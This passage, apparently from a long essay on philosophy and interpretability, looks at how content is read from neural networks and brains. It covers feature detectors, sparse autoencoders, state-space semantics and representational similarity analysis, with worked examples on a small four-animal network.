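| Contrast detectors | a sharp edge that moves into the field, even after it stops | 2° |
| Convexity detectors | a small dark object, or a corner of a larger one | 7° |
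| Moving-edge detectors | any visible edge, but only while it moves | 12° |
| Dimming detectors | a drop in the amount of light, especially at the centre | 15° |

Lettvin and colleagues found the convexity detectors the most remarkable. The fibre did not respond when they moved a dark square wider than the receptive field into the field edge first, but it responded well when a corner entered first. It also did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They write that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

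The photograph is a good control because it rules out that the fibre responds simply to movement or to small dark shapes. It does not show that the fibre detects bugs, since the fly-sized object was not a bug. In a 1964 study of the rabbit's retina, the physiologist Horace Barlow and two colleagues agreed with many of these ideas but wrote, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

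Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the eye interprets the image before the brain receives anything. They compared the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports types of cloud to a weather station in code. Although he is looking at patterns of light, his code describes clouds, so nobody could work it out by showing him flashes.

The analogy assumes that somebody at the station reads the reports. Lettvin and colleagues had some evidence of this. The four groups of fibres end in four separate layers of the frog's visual brain, and each layer forms a map of the retina. About three months after they cut the optic nerve in a few frogs, the fibres had grown back to the right layers. The anatomy suggests that the brain keeps the four kinds of signal separate, which recordings from single fibres could not have shown.

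### Barlow's neuron doctrine and Hinton's family trees

Barlow recalls in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that at first neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had pioneered the work with spots of light, believed much of what Lettvin's group reported. But in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) he extended the idea of feature detection to perception as a whole. In what he called "speculative dogmas", he proposed that what we perceive at any moment corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number. On his account, each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those we name with a single word, and the faster it fires, the more certain it is that the pattern is present. If he was right, anyone who knew what each neuron stood for could tell what an animal perceives from a list of the active ones.

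In the 1980s, backpropagation let researchers see which detectors a network would develop by itself. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, connected to a group of six hidden units. Because only one person's input was on at a time, the weights from that input showed how the person affected each hidden unit, as they do in the four-animal network.

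One of the six units mainly distinguished English from Italian people. A second depended on a person's generation, and a third on the branch of the family. The inputs did not give a person's nationality or generation, and the training targets concerned only the final answers. The network developed these detectors because they helped it find the answer, since an English person's relatives in these trees are all English and a father is always one generation older than his child.

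The network supports only part of Barlow's doctrine. Its hidden units respond to features that we can name, but none stands for a particular person. Each person corresponds to a pattern across the six units. This is a distributed representation, in which each unit also helps to represent many different things (Hinton, 1986). One advantage is that what the network learns about one person automatically affects its answers about people with similar patterns. However, someone reading content from single units could find "English" but not any particular English person.

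### Edge detectors that measure curvature

We can name the units in Hinton's network with some confidence because we know what the network is for and can see how nationality and generation help. Physiologists, by contrast, had described many neurons in the visual cortex as edge or bar detectors because edges and bars made them fire. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) gave a reason to doubt these descriptions.

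Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out how simple geometrical surfaces curve from the gradual changes of light and dark across their images. The receptive fields of the trained hidden units were surprisingly similar to those of the supposed edge and bar detectors in the visual cortex, neurons that nobody had previously connected with shading.

A small example shows how a unit that measures curvature could pass for a bar detector. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of three neighbouring points, with weights of −1, 2 and −1. If we light a matt cylinder from the front, it is brightest along the middle and darker at the sides, where the surface turns away from the light. At a distance $x$ from the middle of a cylinder of radius $R$, its brightness is $\sqrt{1-x^2/R^2}$. With the three points one unit of length apart, the responses are as follows:

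| Stimulus | Brightness at the three points | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flat surface | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Gently curved surface ($R=2$) | 0.866, 1, 0.866 | 0.27 |
| Sharply curved surface ($R=1.25$) | 0.6, 1, 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Bright bar on a black background | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

A physiologist who tested this unit would find that it responds most strongly to a bar, and might well call it a bar detector. But if the unit only receives images of smooth surfaces, and its activity goes to an output that represents curvature, then its function is to measure curvature. If we put an identical unit in a second network and connected it to an output that counts stripes, it would respond to every stimulus in the same way.

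Lehky and Sejnowski conclude that what a neuron does is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone. We also need to know its connections to later stages of processing, which they call its projective field. Their result shows only that the responses of neurons in the visual cortex to bars are compatible with measuring curvature, not that the neurons do measure it. The projective field is harder to interpret in a brain than in their network. They knew that the network's outputs stood for curvature because they had set the training targets. The outgoing connections of a neuron in the visual cortex mostly lead to other neurons, whose content we would also have to establish.

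Some units, like the unused third unit in version B, have no projective field. On the detection account, that unit represents "robin or salmon" as well as any unit could, but this content could not explain anything the network does.

### The firing pin and the organism

We might therefore require that something downstream also responds to a detector. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that this is still not enough. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he says that anyone who posits a representation must explain how it functions as one, which he calls the job description challenge. He illustrates it with a compass. The needle depends reliably on magnetic north, and this may explain why it is about north rather than something else. But the needle serves as a representation because somebody learns directions from it, and a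 person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that. In Martínez's terms, a reliable response may help answer the content question without answering the status question.

In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, Tonneau (2011) reports Ramsey's best-known counterexample, the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves reliably when somebody pulls the trigger, its movement makes the gun fire, and the designers put it there for this purpose. So it passes even the stricter test of theorists such as Fred Dretske, who require a detector to have the function of responding to what it detects. But it does not represent anything. Ramsey thinks that calling such a relay a representation is like calling something a pump and then explaining that it works by absorbing a chemical, which is how a sponge works.

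If feature detectors are only relays, the method is closer to behaviourism than it seems. Ramsey suspects that much of neuroscience and connectionism is drifting back towards behaviourism, because these theories often call internal states representations but describe them simply as links between stimulus and response. Some of the frog's fibres do slightly more than pass a signal on. In some contrast detectors, Lettvin and colleagues recorded a low level of activity for at least a minute after they turned off the light, but only if an edge had been in the field beforehand. This resembles a memory of the edge. However, a bell also keeps ringing after somebody strikes it, so persistence alone does not answer Ramsey's objection.

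*Representation Re-construed* defends the scientists. It proposes that a state $s$ represents a state of affairs $p$ if two conditions hold:

1. $p$ regularly and reliably causes $s$.
2. $s$ is a functional state of a mechanism that produces behaviour in an organism.

Here we regard a system as an "organism" when we attribute goals and behaviour to it, believe that the behaviour promotes the goals, and believe that mechanisms inside the system produce the behaviour. Most of us see frogs this way, but not guns, which explains why scientists say that a frog's cells represent flies but never that a firing pin represents a trigger. Herbert, a robot that roamed a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. We can describe it as wanting cans, but we hesitate to take this literally, and we are equally hesitant to say that it represents them.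 The second condition also excludes the extra unit in version B, which plays no part in producing the network's behaviour.

This is a plausible account of how scientists use the word, but the paper explicitly leaves open what makes a state a representation. Ramsey's complaint was that the scientists' usage is mistaken, and describing it accurately does not answer him. Suppose we attached a gun to a robot that hunted for targets by itself. We would readily construe the robot as an organism, so the gun's firing pin would meet both conditions, although it would work exactly as it did before. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a condition on how the system uses the state, as well as one on what kind of system the state belongs to.

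Ramsey has such a condition. He accepts internal structures as representations when a system uses them as a model of something else, as a rat might use an internal map to find its way through a maze. A picture or a map represents something because a person uses it to. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's own analysis casts doubt on every kind of internal representation, including these models, since nobody inside the head uses them that way.

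### Why single units respond to unrelated things

Many units also have no single feature to find, which is a practical problem for feature detection. Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several features or to combinations of them. Poldrack describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze. Using an encoding model, they found that these neurons responded to many more aspects of the mouse's experience than earlier theories had predicted. Researchers who study artificial networks call a unit polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated.

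One possible reason is that the features a network uses may not line up with its individual units, as in version A after a 45° rotation of its hidden layer. The detectors still exist as directions in activation space, but we can miss them if we look at units one at a time.

The other reason is that a network may need more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks manage this by giving features overlapping patterns of activity, which works as long as few of the features are present at once. Suppose a network with four hidden units has to keep track of six topics, and gives each topic a different pair of units:

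| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who recorded only from unit 1 would find that it responds to birds, dates and tennis, and might conclude that it represents nothing in particular. But the rest of the network can recover the topic. An output unit for birds can add the activations of units 1 and 2, subtract 1, and treat any negative result as zero. Its activation is 1 for birds and 0 for the other topics. The scheme fails when topics occur together. A text about birds and music would activate all four units, so the output units for all six topics would come on.

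### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers should look for detectors among directions instead of units. They rarely know in advance which directions to look for, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It re-expresses each activation pattern $h$ as a longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the pattern from the list:

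$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}$$

In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. For the network with six topics, a good autoencoder would have one feature per topic. When the text is about birds, it would turn on only the birds feature and reconstruct the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) from that feature. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate each feature most and describe what these have in common, as they would for a neuron.

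By mid-2024, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. It often produces features that are easier to describe than single units. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, reports several systematic failures.

Some features are unreliable detectors even when they have an obvious description. A feature might respond to words that start with S but not to "short", because a more specific feature for "short" responds instead. The survey calls this absorption. It happens because the training objective penalises two active features more than one. Someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may also split into several. This can be an improvement, as when a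 feature for "bank" divides into investment banks and river banks, but the survey gives no autoencoder size at which the division is correct.

The features also depend on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights, often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Because the model under study is the same in both runs, a feature that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about what the model represents.

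Part of this instability may come from the activation patterns themselves. If features overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can produce the same pattern. In the network with six topics, (1, 1, 1, 1) could be birds and music, dates and law, or tennis and recipes, each using exactly two features. Even a carefully trained autoencoder could not determine from this pattern alone which pair was present. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one valid approximate description of the activity rather than as the model's true features. They see some promise in retraining the language model together with the autoencoder so that features overlap less, which makes the model easier to read but also changes it.

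The features also do not capture everything the model uses. Cross-layer transcoders, a related tool, reconstruct part of the computation in each layer from sparse features. When researchers replaced that part of an 18-layer language model with the reconstruction, the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The features therefore missed or distorted much of what determined the original model's answers. According to the survey, improvements on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity also do not reliably make features more useful for practical tasks.

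A different check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), using language models with random weights. To score the features automatically, they had another language model describe each one, then measured how well the descriptions predicted when the features would be active. Features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

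This can happen because even a random network passes on differences between its inputs, and a feature needs nothing more to respond to a particular word. In the four-animal network, for example, detectors can easily arise by chance. If each weight from an animal to a hidden unit is equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit has a one in sixteen chance of being positive for both birds and negative for both fish. An untrained layer of 100 such units would contain about six bird detectors on average.

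## Reading content from distances between activation patterns

Recordings from one unit at a time don't show how a network's activation patterns relate to one another. Rotating the hidden layer changes what each unit responds to but preserves the distances between patterns, so these distances may reveal a grouping that someone examining the units one by one would miss.

### Churchland's state-space semantics

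The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that each concept corresponds to a region of activation space, and that the closer two regions are, the more similar their concepts are in meaning. This view is known as state-space semantics. Fodor and Lepore, two of its main critics, discuss Churchland's example of a space for faces in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). Each dimension corresponds to a property that affects how similar faces look, such as nose width, and each face has a position on every dimension. The example has three dimensions, but Churchland thought that people probably use at least twenty.

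Churchland also used a real network, which Garrison Cottrell and a colleague had trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. According to Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, the network identified the same people in 98% of new photographs and correctly judged the sex of strangers about 80% of the time. Its hidden-layer activation patterns fell into one region for faces and another for everything else. The face region was divided into male and female parts, each containing a smaller region for each person. Churchland treated the average of the patterns in a region as that category's prototype, or most typical example. A pattern halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous sex.

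State-space semantics would explain several findings in psychology. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention that people largely agree about which things are similar, that they recognise a word faster after a related word, and that some members of a category seem more typical than others. If concepts are regions of state space, a related word might put the system closer to the region for the next word, and a typical bird such as a robin would be nearer to the bird prototype than a penguin would.

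### The problem of comparing two spaces

Fodor and Lepore first published their objection to Churchland in 1992. It concerns what happens when we compare the concepts of two different people, or two networks:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we need to know that we have the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. We cannot compare a position that gives the width of a nose with one that gives a person's age.
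3. The dimensions must be the same in meaning, so one of your dimensions must represent the width of noses if one of mine does.
4. We therefore need to know when something in your mind has the same content as something in mine, which is what the theory was supposed to tell us.

Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". One network may have 80 hidden units and another 100, and even if both have 80, the fifth unit in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other.

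One possible reply is that only sensory properties can be dimensions. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland believed this "deep down", and they accept that it would solve the problem. But they find it very implausible that we could build concepts such as *philosopher* or *Nebraska* out of sensory properties alone.

### Laakso and Cottrell's answer

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but deny that we must match the dimensions of two spaces to compare these relations. It is enough to compare the distances. Their procedure has three steps:

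1. Present the same $m$ stimuli to both networks and record the hidden pattern for each.
2. Within each network, calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of patterns. This gives two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the patterns for stimuli $i$ and $j$ in the first network, $d'_{ij}$ is the corresponding distance in the second, and a bar marks the average of a list, the correlation is

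$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(d'_{ij}-\bar d')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d'_{ij}-\bar d')^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the distances in one network are proportional to those in the other, around 0 if the two lists of distances are unrelated, and negative if large distances in one network tend to go with small distances in the other.

The two networks can have different numbers of units, because the procedure never compares a unit in one with a unit in the other. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the patterns in one network together doesn't affect the result, because the distances stay the same. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number also has no effect, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

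Before this, researchers had mostly compared networks by eye. They grouped the closest activation patterns into pairs, then grouped the pairs, and so on until they had a tree. In a tree for NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, the sounds of "k" and hard "c" were neighbours, and the main branches separated vowels from consonants. Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two such trees were.

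Churchland adopted their method in 1998 and revised the theory to fit it. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes the new version. A point's content now depends on its position relative to the other contentful points, rather than to the axes of the space, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

Churchland also proposed another measure, which compares the distances between prototypes. If the prototypes A and B are a distance $AB$ apart in one network and $A'B'$ apart in the other, the similarity is

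$$1-\text{average}\left(\frac{|AB-A'B'|}{AB+A'B'}\right)$$

over all pairs of prototypes. If every distance in the second network is twice as large as in the first, each fraction is 1/3, so this measure gives 0.67 where Laakso and Cottrell's gives 1. Townsend compared the two measures, found that they can disagree, and preferred Laakso and Cottrell's.

### Networks that sort colours

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured how much light each sample reflected at different wavelengths. In their first experiment, they encoded these data for the networks in four different ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species.

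| Encoding | What the input units receive | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 light readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | the same readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | the same readings, each spread over five units as a smooth bump | 60 |
| Sequential | the sample's number in the list, with one unit for each digit | 3 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They compared two networks by correlating their lists of 196,251 distances. Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks with the real, binary and Gaussian encodings also correlated above 0.8 with one another, and somewhat less with networks that received only the sequential numbers.

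The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real one with 61 readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The average correlations for the rest were as follows:

| What Laakso and Cottrell compared | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units | 0.93 | 0.93 |
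| Ten networks with five hidden units and different starting weights | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Each network's hidden patterns and its own inputs | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The low numbers in the last row show that training had given the networks a new arrangement, not just a copy of the arrangement of their inputs. The new arrangement was nearly the same whether a network had three hidden units or ten, which answers the part of Fodor and Lepore's objection about the number of dimensions. Townsend repeated both experiments and got similar results.

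The evidence that different "species" come to agree is weaker. The real and Gaussian encodings already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so networks trained on them unsurprisingly developed similar hidden layers. The sequential encoding was a better test because it was almost unrelated to the others, but the samples were listed in order of colour, so a sample's number carried information about its category. In the second experiment, networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time.

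### The method applied to the four-animal network

The network's four animals form six pairs, so we can carry out the whole procedure by hand. Version B adds a hidden unit that doesn't affect the outputs, version C makes one hidden unit ten times as active, and version D crosses A's connections to the outputs.

| Pair | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and canary | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Robin and salmon | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
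| Robin and trout | 1.41 | 6.16 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Canary and salmon | 1.41 | 6.16 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Canary and trout | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Salmon and trout | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with A** | 1 | −0.47 | 1 | 1 |

Versions A and B behave identically, but their distances correlate at −0.47. Versions A and D disagree about every animal, yet their distances correlate at 1. A low correlation can therefore reflect a difference that no test of behaviour would find, and a perfect correlation is possible even when behaviour differs completely.

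Churchland could welcome the result for version D. If the network processes a robin as version A does and then gives the wrong answer, its hidden patterns should have the same content as version A's, and they do get the same score. The result for version B is harder to accept, because the distance of 6 between the robin and the canary comes entirely from a unit that affects nothing, yet counts for more in the score than the difference between birds and fish. Braun and colleagues found the same weakness in larger networks, where changes that preserved a network's function could produce almost any set of similarities.

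### High scores from categories alone

Two networks can also get a high score without sharing an arrangement of concepts. Suppose both learn to recognise ten people from eight photographs of each. Training pushes photographs of the same person together and photographs of different people apart, so that the distance is always 1 for the same person and 9, 10 or 11 for different people. Even if the distances between different people in one network are unrelated to those in the other, the two full lists of distances will correlate at over 0.9, because both have the same contrast between small and large distances.

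Townsend found that this happens in practice. He trained networks to recognise faces from two collections of photographs, one of which had ten people with eight photographs each. He then calculated the correlation Laakso and Cottrell's way, using all the photographs, and again using only the average pattern for each person.

| Hidden units | Photographs | All patterns | Average pattern for each person |
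|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | first collection | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | second collection | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | first collection | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | second collection | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks recognised people accurately and had high scores by the original method, but there was almost no agreement between networks in which people had similar average patterns. This matters for Churchland's theory, which identifies similarity of meaning with closeness between concepts, because the average pattern for each person is the nearest thing these networks have to a concept of that person. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had only five categories, so their high scores may also have come partly from the difference between samples in the same category and samples in different ones.

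### Whether similar content is enough

Fodor and Lepore argue in their 1999 reply that similarity of content could not replace sameness of content even if we could measure it. One reason is that a theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state quite similar to being dead, but "is dead" isn't true of him. If "is dead" meant only something similar to being dead, we could not say when "Nixon is dead" was true.

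Another reason concerns how the meanings of words combine. "Brown dog" and "brown cat" make sense together because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. Similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next. A cat is similar to a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not much like an explosion. Fodor and Lepore think any chain of merely similar meanings could likewise end with a meaning unlike the first.

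They also doubt that similar contents could explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with an imitation, even one carefully made to resemble a diamond. Any two things are similar in some respect, and a person's choice can depend on which respect it is. A single number for the similarity of two networks does not specify the respects in which they are similar.

These arguments would be decisive if Churchland wanted a traditional theory of meaning with similarity in place of sameness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism points out that most supporters of similarity-based theories reject many assumptions of traditional ones. And someone who wants to know whether a network represents birds may not need a full theory of meaning for sentences. The problem about respects is harder to avoid, because it arises even for the simple claim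 that two networks represent robins similarly.

Fodor and Lepore also complain that Laakso and Cottrell answered the wrong question. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose, while those of a neural space are the activations of neurons or units. Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare neural spaces with different numbers of units, but the objection they were answering was about semantic spaces whose dimensions have different meanings. Even if two brains are in similar states by some neural measure, it takes a further argument to show that the states have similar contents.

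Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who both describe rocks by how hard, dark and heavy they are, and who agree on all three. But one of them also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match perfectly on the dimensions they share but still seem very different. Similarly, a group of neurons in a certain state might make an animal flee, but do something else in the same state as part of a larger brain.

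In Churchland's revised theory, content also depends on what in the environment causes a state, which answers part of this complaint. But Fodor and Lepore ask why we would then need the space at all. If a dimension represents redness because red things affect it, then a state could represent dogs because dogs affect it, whatever its distance from the state for cats. Laakso and Cottrell's procedure also relies on the environment, because the researcher labels each pattern with the stimulus that produced it and would not otherwise know which distances to compare.

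### Different knowledge of the same thing

Two people rarely know exactly the same things about anything. Fodor and Lepore imagine that your concept of Nebraska is just like mine, except that you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. They ask how many such differences there can be before our concepts stop being similar. This is the problem of collateral information, which is what each of us knows about a thing beyond what we need to have the concept of it.

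Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland's supporters cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the concept of a grandmother. Your grandmother and mine have different names, faces, ages and characters. If everything we know about them affects the positions of our activation patterns, the distances between patterns will differ a lot between your brain and mine, even though we both understand the word.

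Laakso and Cottrell's networks could not show this effect because they all learned from the same 627 samples. We can reproduce it in the four-animal network by giving the third unit in version B a meaning. Suppose that it records whether an animal has any red on it, and that the robin and the salmon do. Version A doesn't have this information. Changing the size of the unit's weights changes how strongly it affects the hidden pattern:

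| Size of the third unit's weights | Correlation with version A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.47 |

All four networks distinguish birds from fish in the same way, and the one extra fact never affects their answers. Yet when the extra fact has weights of 1, as large as those that distinguish birds from fish, it removes the correlation altogether. The method gives a number for each case, but it gives no cutoff at which two networks stop sharing a concept of birds and no rule for which differences should count.

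One could reduce the problem by choosing the stimuli carefully. If we compare only patterns for animals that have no red on them, this difference disappears. But then we have decided in advance that colour is irrelevant to the concept, and Fodor and Lepore say the theory needs to justify that kind of decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes collateral information as a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by the functional relations between brain states, and leaves it open.

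### Clusters as the vehicles of content

Shea keeps part of Churchland's approach but drops the part that causes this trouble. He observes that a trained network's hidden patterns often fall into clusters, with the patterns in each cluster close together and far from those in other clusters. He proposes that the clusters are the vehicles of content. All the patterns in a cluster then have the same content, and the exact distance between clusters is not part of what they represent.

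To find out what a cluster represents, Shea looks at the training samples that the network classifies correctly and that fall into the cluster. The cluster represents the property that

- these samples have in common,
- distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and
- is relevant to the classification that the network has learned to make.

NETtalk, for example, had to identify individual speech sounds, and its hidden layer grouped them into vowels and consonants in the process. Nobody had specified this grouping, but whether a sound is a vowel is relevant to which sound it is.

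Shea calls the clusters representations because they help to explain how a network succeeds with new samples. A new sample differs from all the old ones at the input. If it falls into an old cluster because it shares a property with the samples already there, we can understand why the rest of the network treats it correctly. His proposal also allows for misrepresentation. If a new consonant falls into the cluster for vowels, the network has represented it as a vowel and will probably give the wrong answer.

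This is a good reply to Fodor and Lepore's complaint about dimensions. They assumed that each hidden unit must stand for a property, so that adding a unit adds a dimension of meaning. If clusters carry the content, two networks with different numbers of units can have clusters with the same contents. Shea therefore treats a high score in Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for similar content, provided the networks form clusters and respond to the same samples in the same way. He does not think a high score is necessary, because two networks could have clusters with the same contents but arrange them differently. On his account, Townsend's smaller networks could all represent the same ten people.

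Shea's account also allows your cluster and mine to both represent grandmothers, even if yours is near the cluster for sailors and mine is near the one for bakers. But Shea gives up a large part of state-space semantics to get this result, since closeness between concepts no longer makes them similar in meaning. The resulting view is closer to the detection account, with clusters instead of units as the detectors.

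Version B shows a remaining difficulty. Dividing its four patterns into two clusters by distance puts the robin with the salmon and the canary with the trout. The members of each cluster share nothing relevant to telling birds from fish. Shea's rule sensibly gives the clusters no content, but we then lose the distinction between birds and fish that the hidden layer does carry. Shea restricts his account to nonlinear networks, and version B is linear, but one can add an unused unit to a nonlinear network too.

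Shea argues that clusters matter because the next layer receives similar input from nearby patterns and will tend to respond to them in similar ways. This is a good reason to group nearby patterns, but it gives us less reason to separate distant ones, because whatever makes them distant may have no effect on the next layer, just as it has none on the outputs of version B.

### Representational similarity analysis

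Neuroscientists now use a version of Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) write in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the dispute between Churchland and his critics played an important part in its development.

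The researcher first arranges the distances within each system in a square table, with a row and a column for every stimulus. This is the dissimilarity matrix. Version A's looks like this:

| | Robin | Canary | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robin** | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| **Canary** | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| **Salmon** | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| **Trout** | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix's diagonal is always zero and its two halves mirror each other, so the researcher correlates only one half with the corresponding half for another system. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, describe the matrix as a summary that leaves out the roles of individual neurons. Researchers can therefore compare a person's brain scan with recordings from single cells in a monkey, even though the two have no parts in common to match. In a well-known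 2008 study, the matrices for 92 pictures were strikingly similar in the two species. In both, pictures of living things were far from pictures of other things, while faces and bodies were closer together.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Of the patterns (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), the first is closer to the third by Euclidean distance (1, against 9 to the second), but closer to the second by angle (0°, against 45° to the third). If making a picture brighter multiplies every neuron's firing rate by the same factor, the new pattern will be some Euclidean distance from the old one, but the angle between them will be zero.

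Dujmović and colleagues cite a comparison of many such measures on brain scans, in which the best measure differed between studies but was the same across brain regions within a study. Researchers also have to choose how to compare the two matrices. Some use the ordinary correlation, and others compare only the rank order of the distances. These choices are practical ones for someone using the method to compare two brain regions, but they are more serious for Churchland, because if distance is similarity of meaning, there should be a fact about which distance is the right one.

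### False matches

Two systems that respond to different features can have similar matrices if those features happen to vary together in the stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues describe one system that responds only to shininess and another that responds only to shape. A light bulb and a glossy balloon are alike in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. If all the stimuli are like this, the matrices will match even though the systems respond to no feature in common.

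Their simplest demonstration uses stimuli that are points on a plane. One system compares points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one set of stimuli, half the points are near (1, 8) and half near (8, 1). These two groups are far apart in both distance and angle, so the matrices are very similar. In the other set, the groups are near (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are far apart in distance but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the similarity between the matrices largely disappears.

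Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in image classifiers. They trained a network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in a late hidden layer. They trained other networks on the same photographs with one coloured pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the category. These networks relied entirely on the pixel, sorting the photographs perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was missing.

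In one condition, the experimenters placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart on the photograph. The network that relied on these pixels matched the first network about as well as another normally trained network did. The match was much weaker when they placed the pixels without regard to the first network's distances, or in the opposite arrangement.

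Dujmović and colleagues used the same trick with brains, arranging small white patches to fit recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that used only the patches matched the monkeys' cells as well as a network trained on natural images. For the human brain, it was enough to put the patches for living things near one another and away from those for objects, and to do the same for faces and bodies, without fitting them to the recordings. The result again matched the brain as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

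The experimenters added these misleading features themselves, so the results do not show that earlier matches between networks and brains were false. But the last experiment does make false matches seem likely in practice. Cats and dogs are more like each other than either is like an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture, so two systems may group them the same way even if one uses shape and the other uses texture. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on more varied stimuli, and changing one feature at a time to see which is responsible for a match.

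The choice of stimuli affects the correlation even between two networks with the same behaviour. On the four animals alone, versions A and C correlate at 1. If we add a fifth stimulus, the robin and the salmon together, the correlation falls to 0.78, because version C puts the pair close to the robin and version A puts it halfway between the robin and the salmon.

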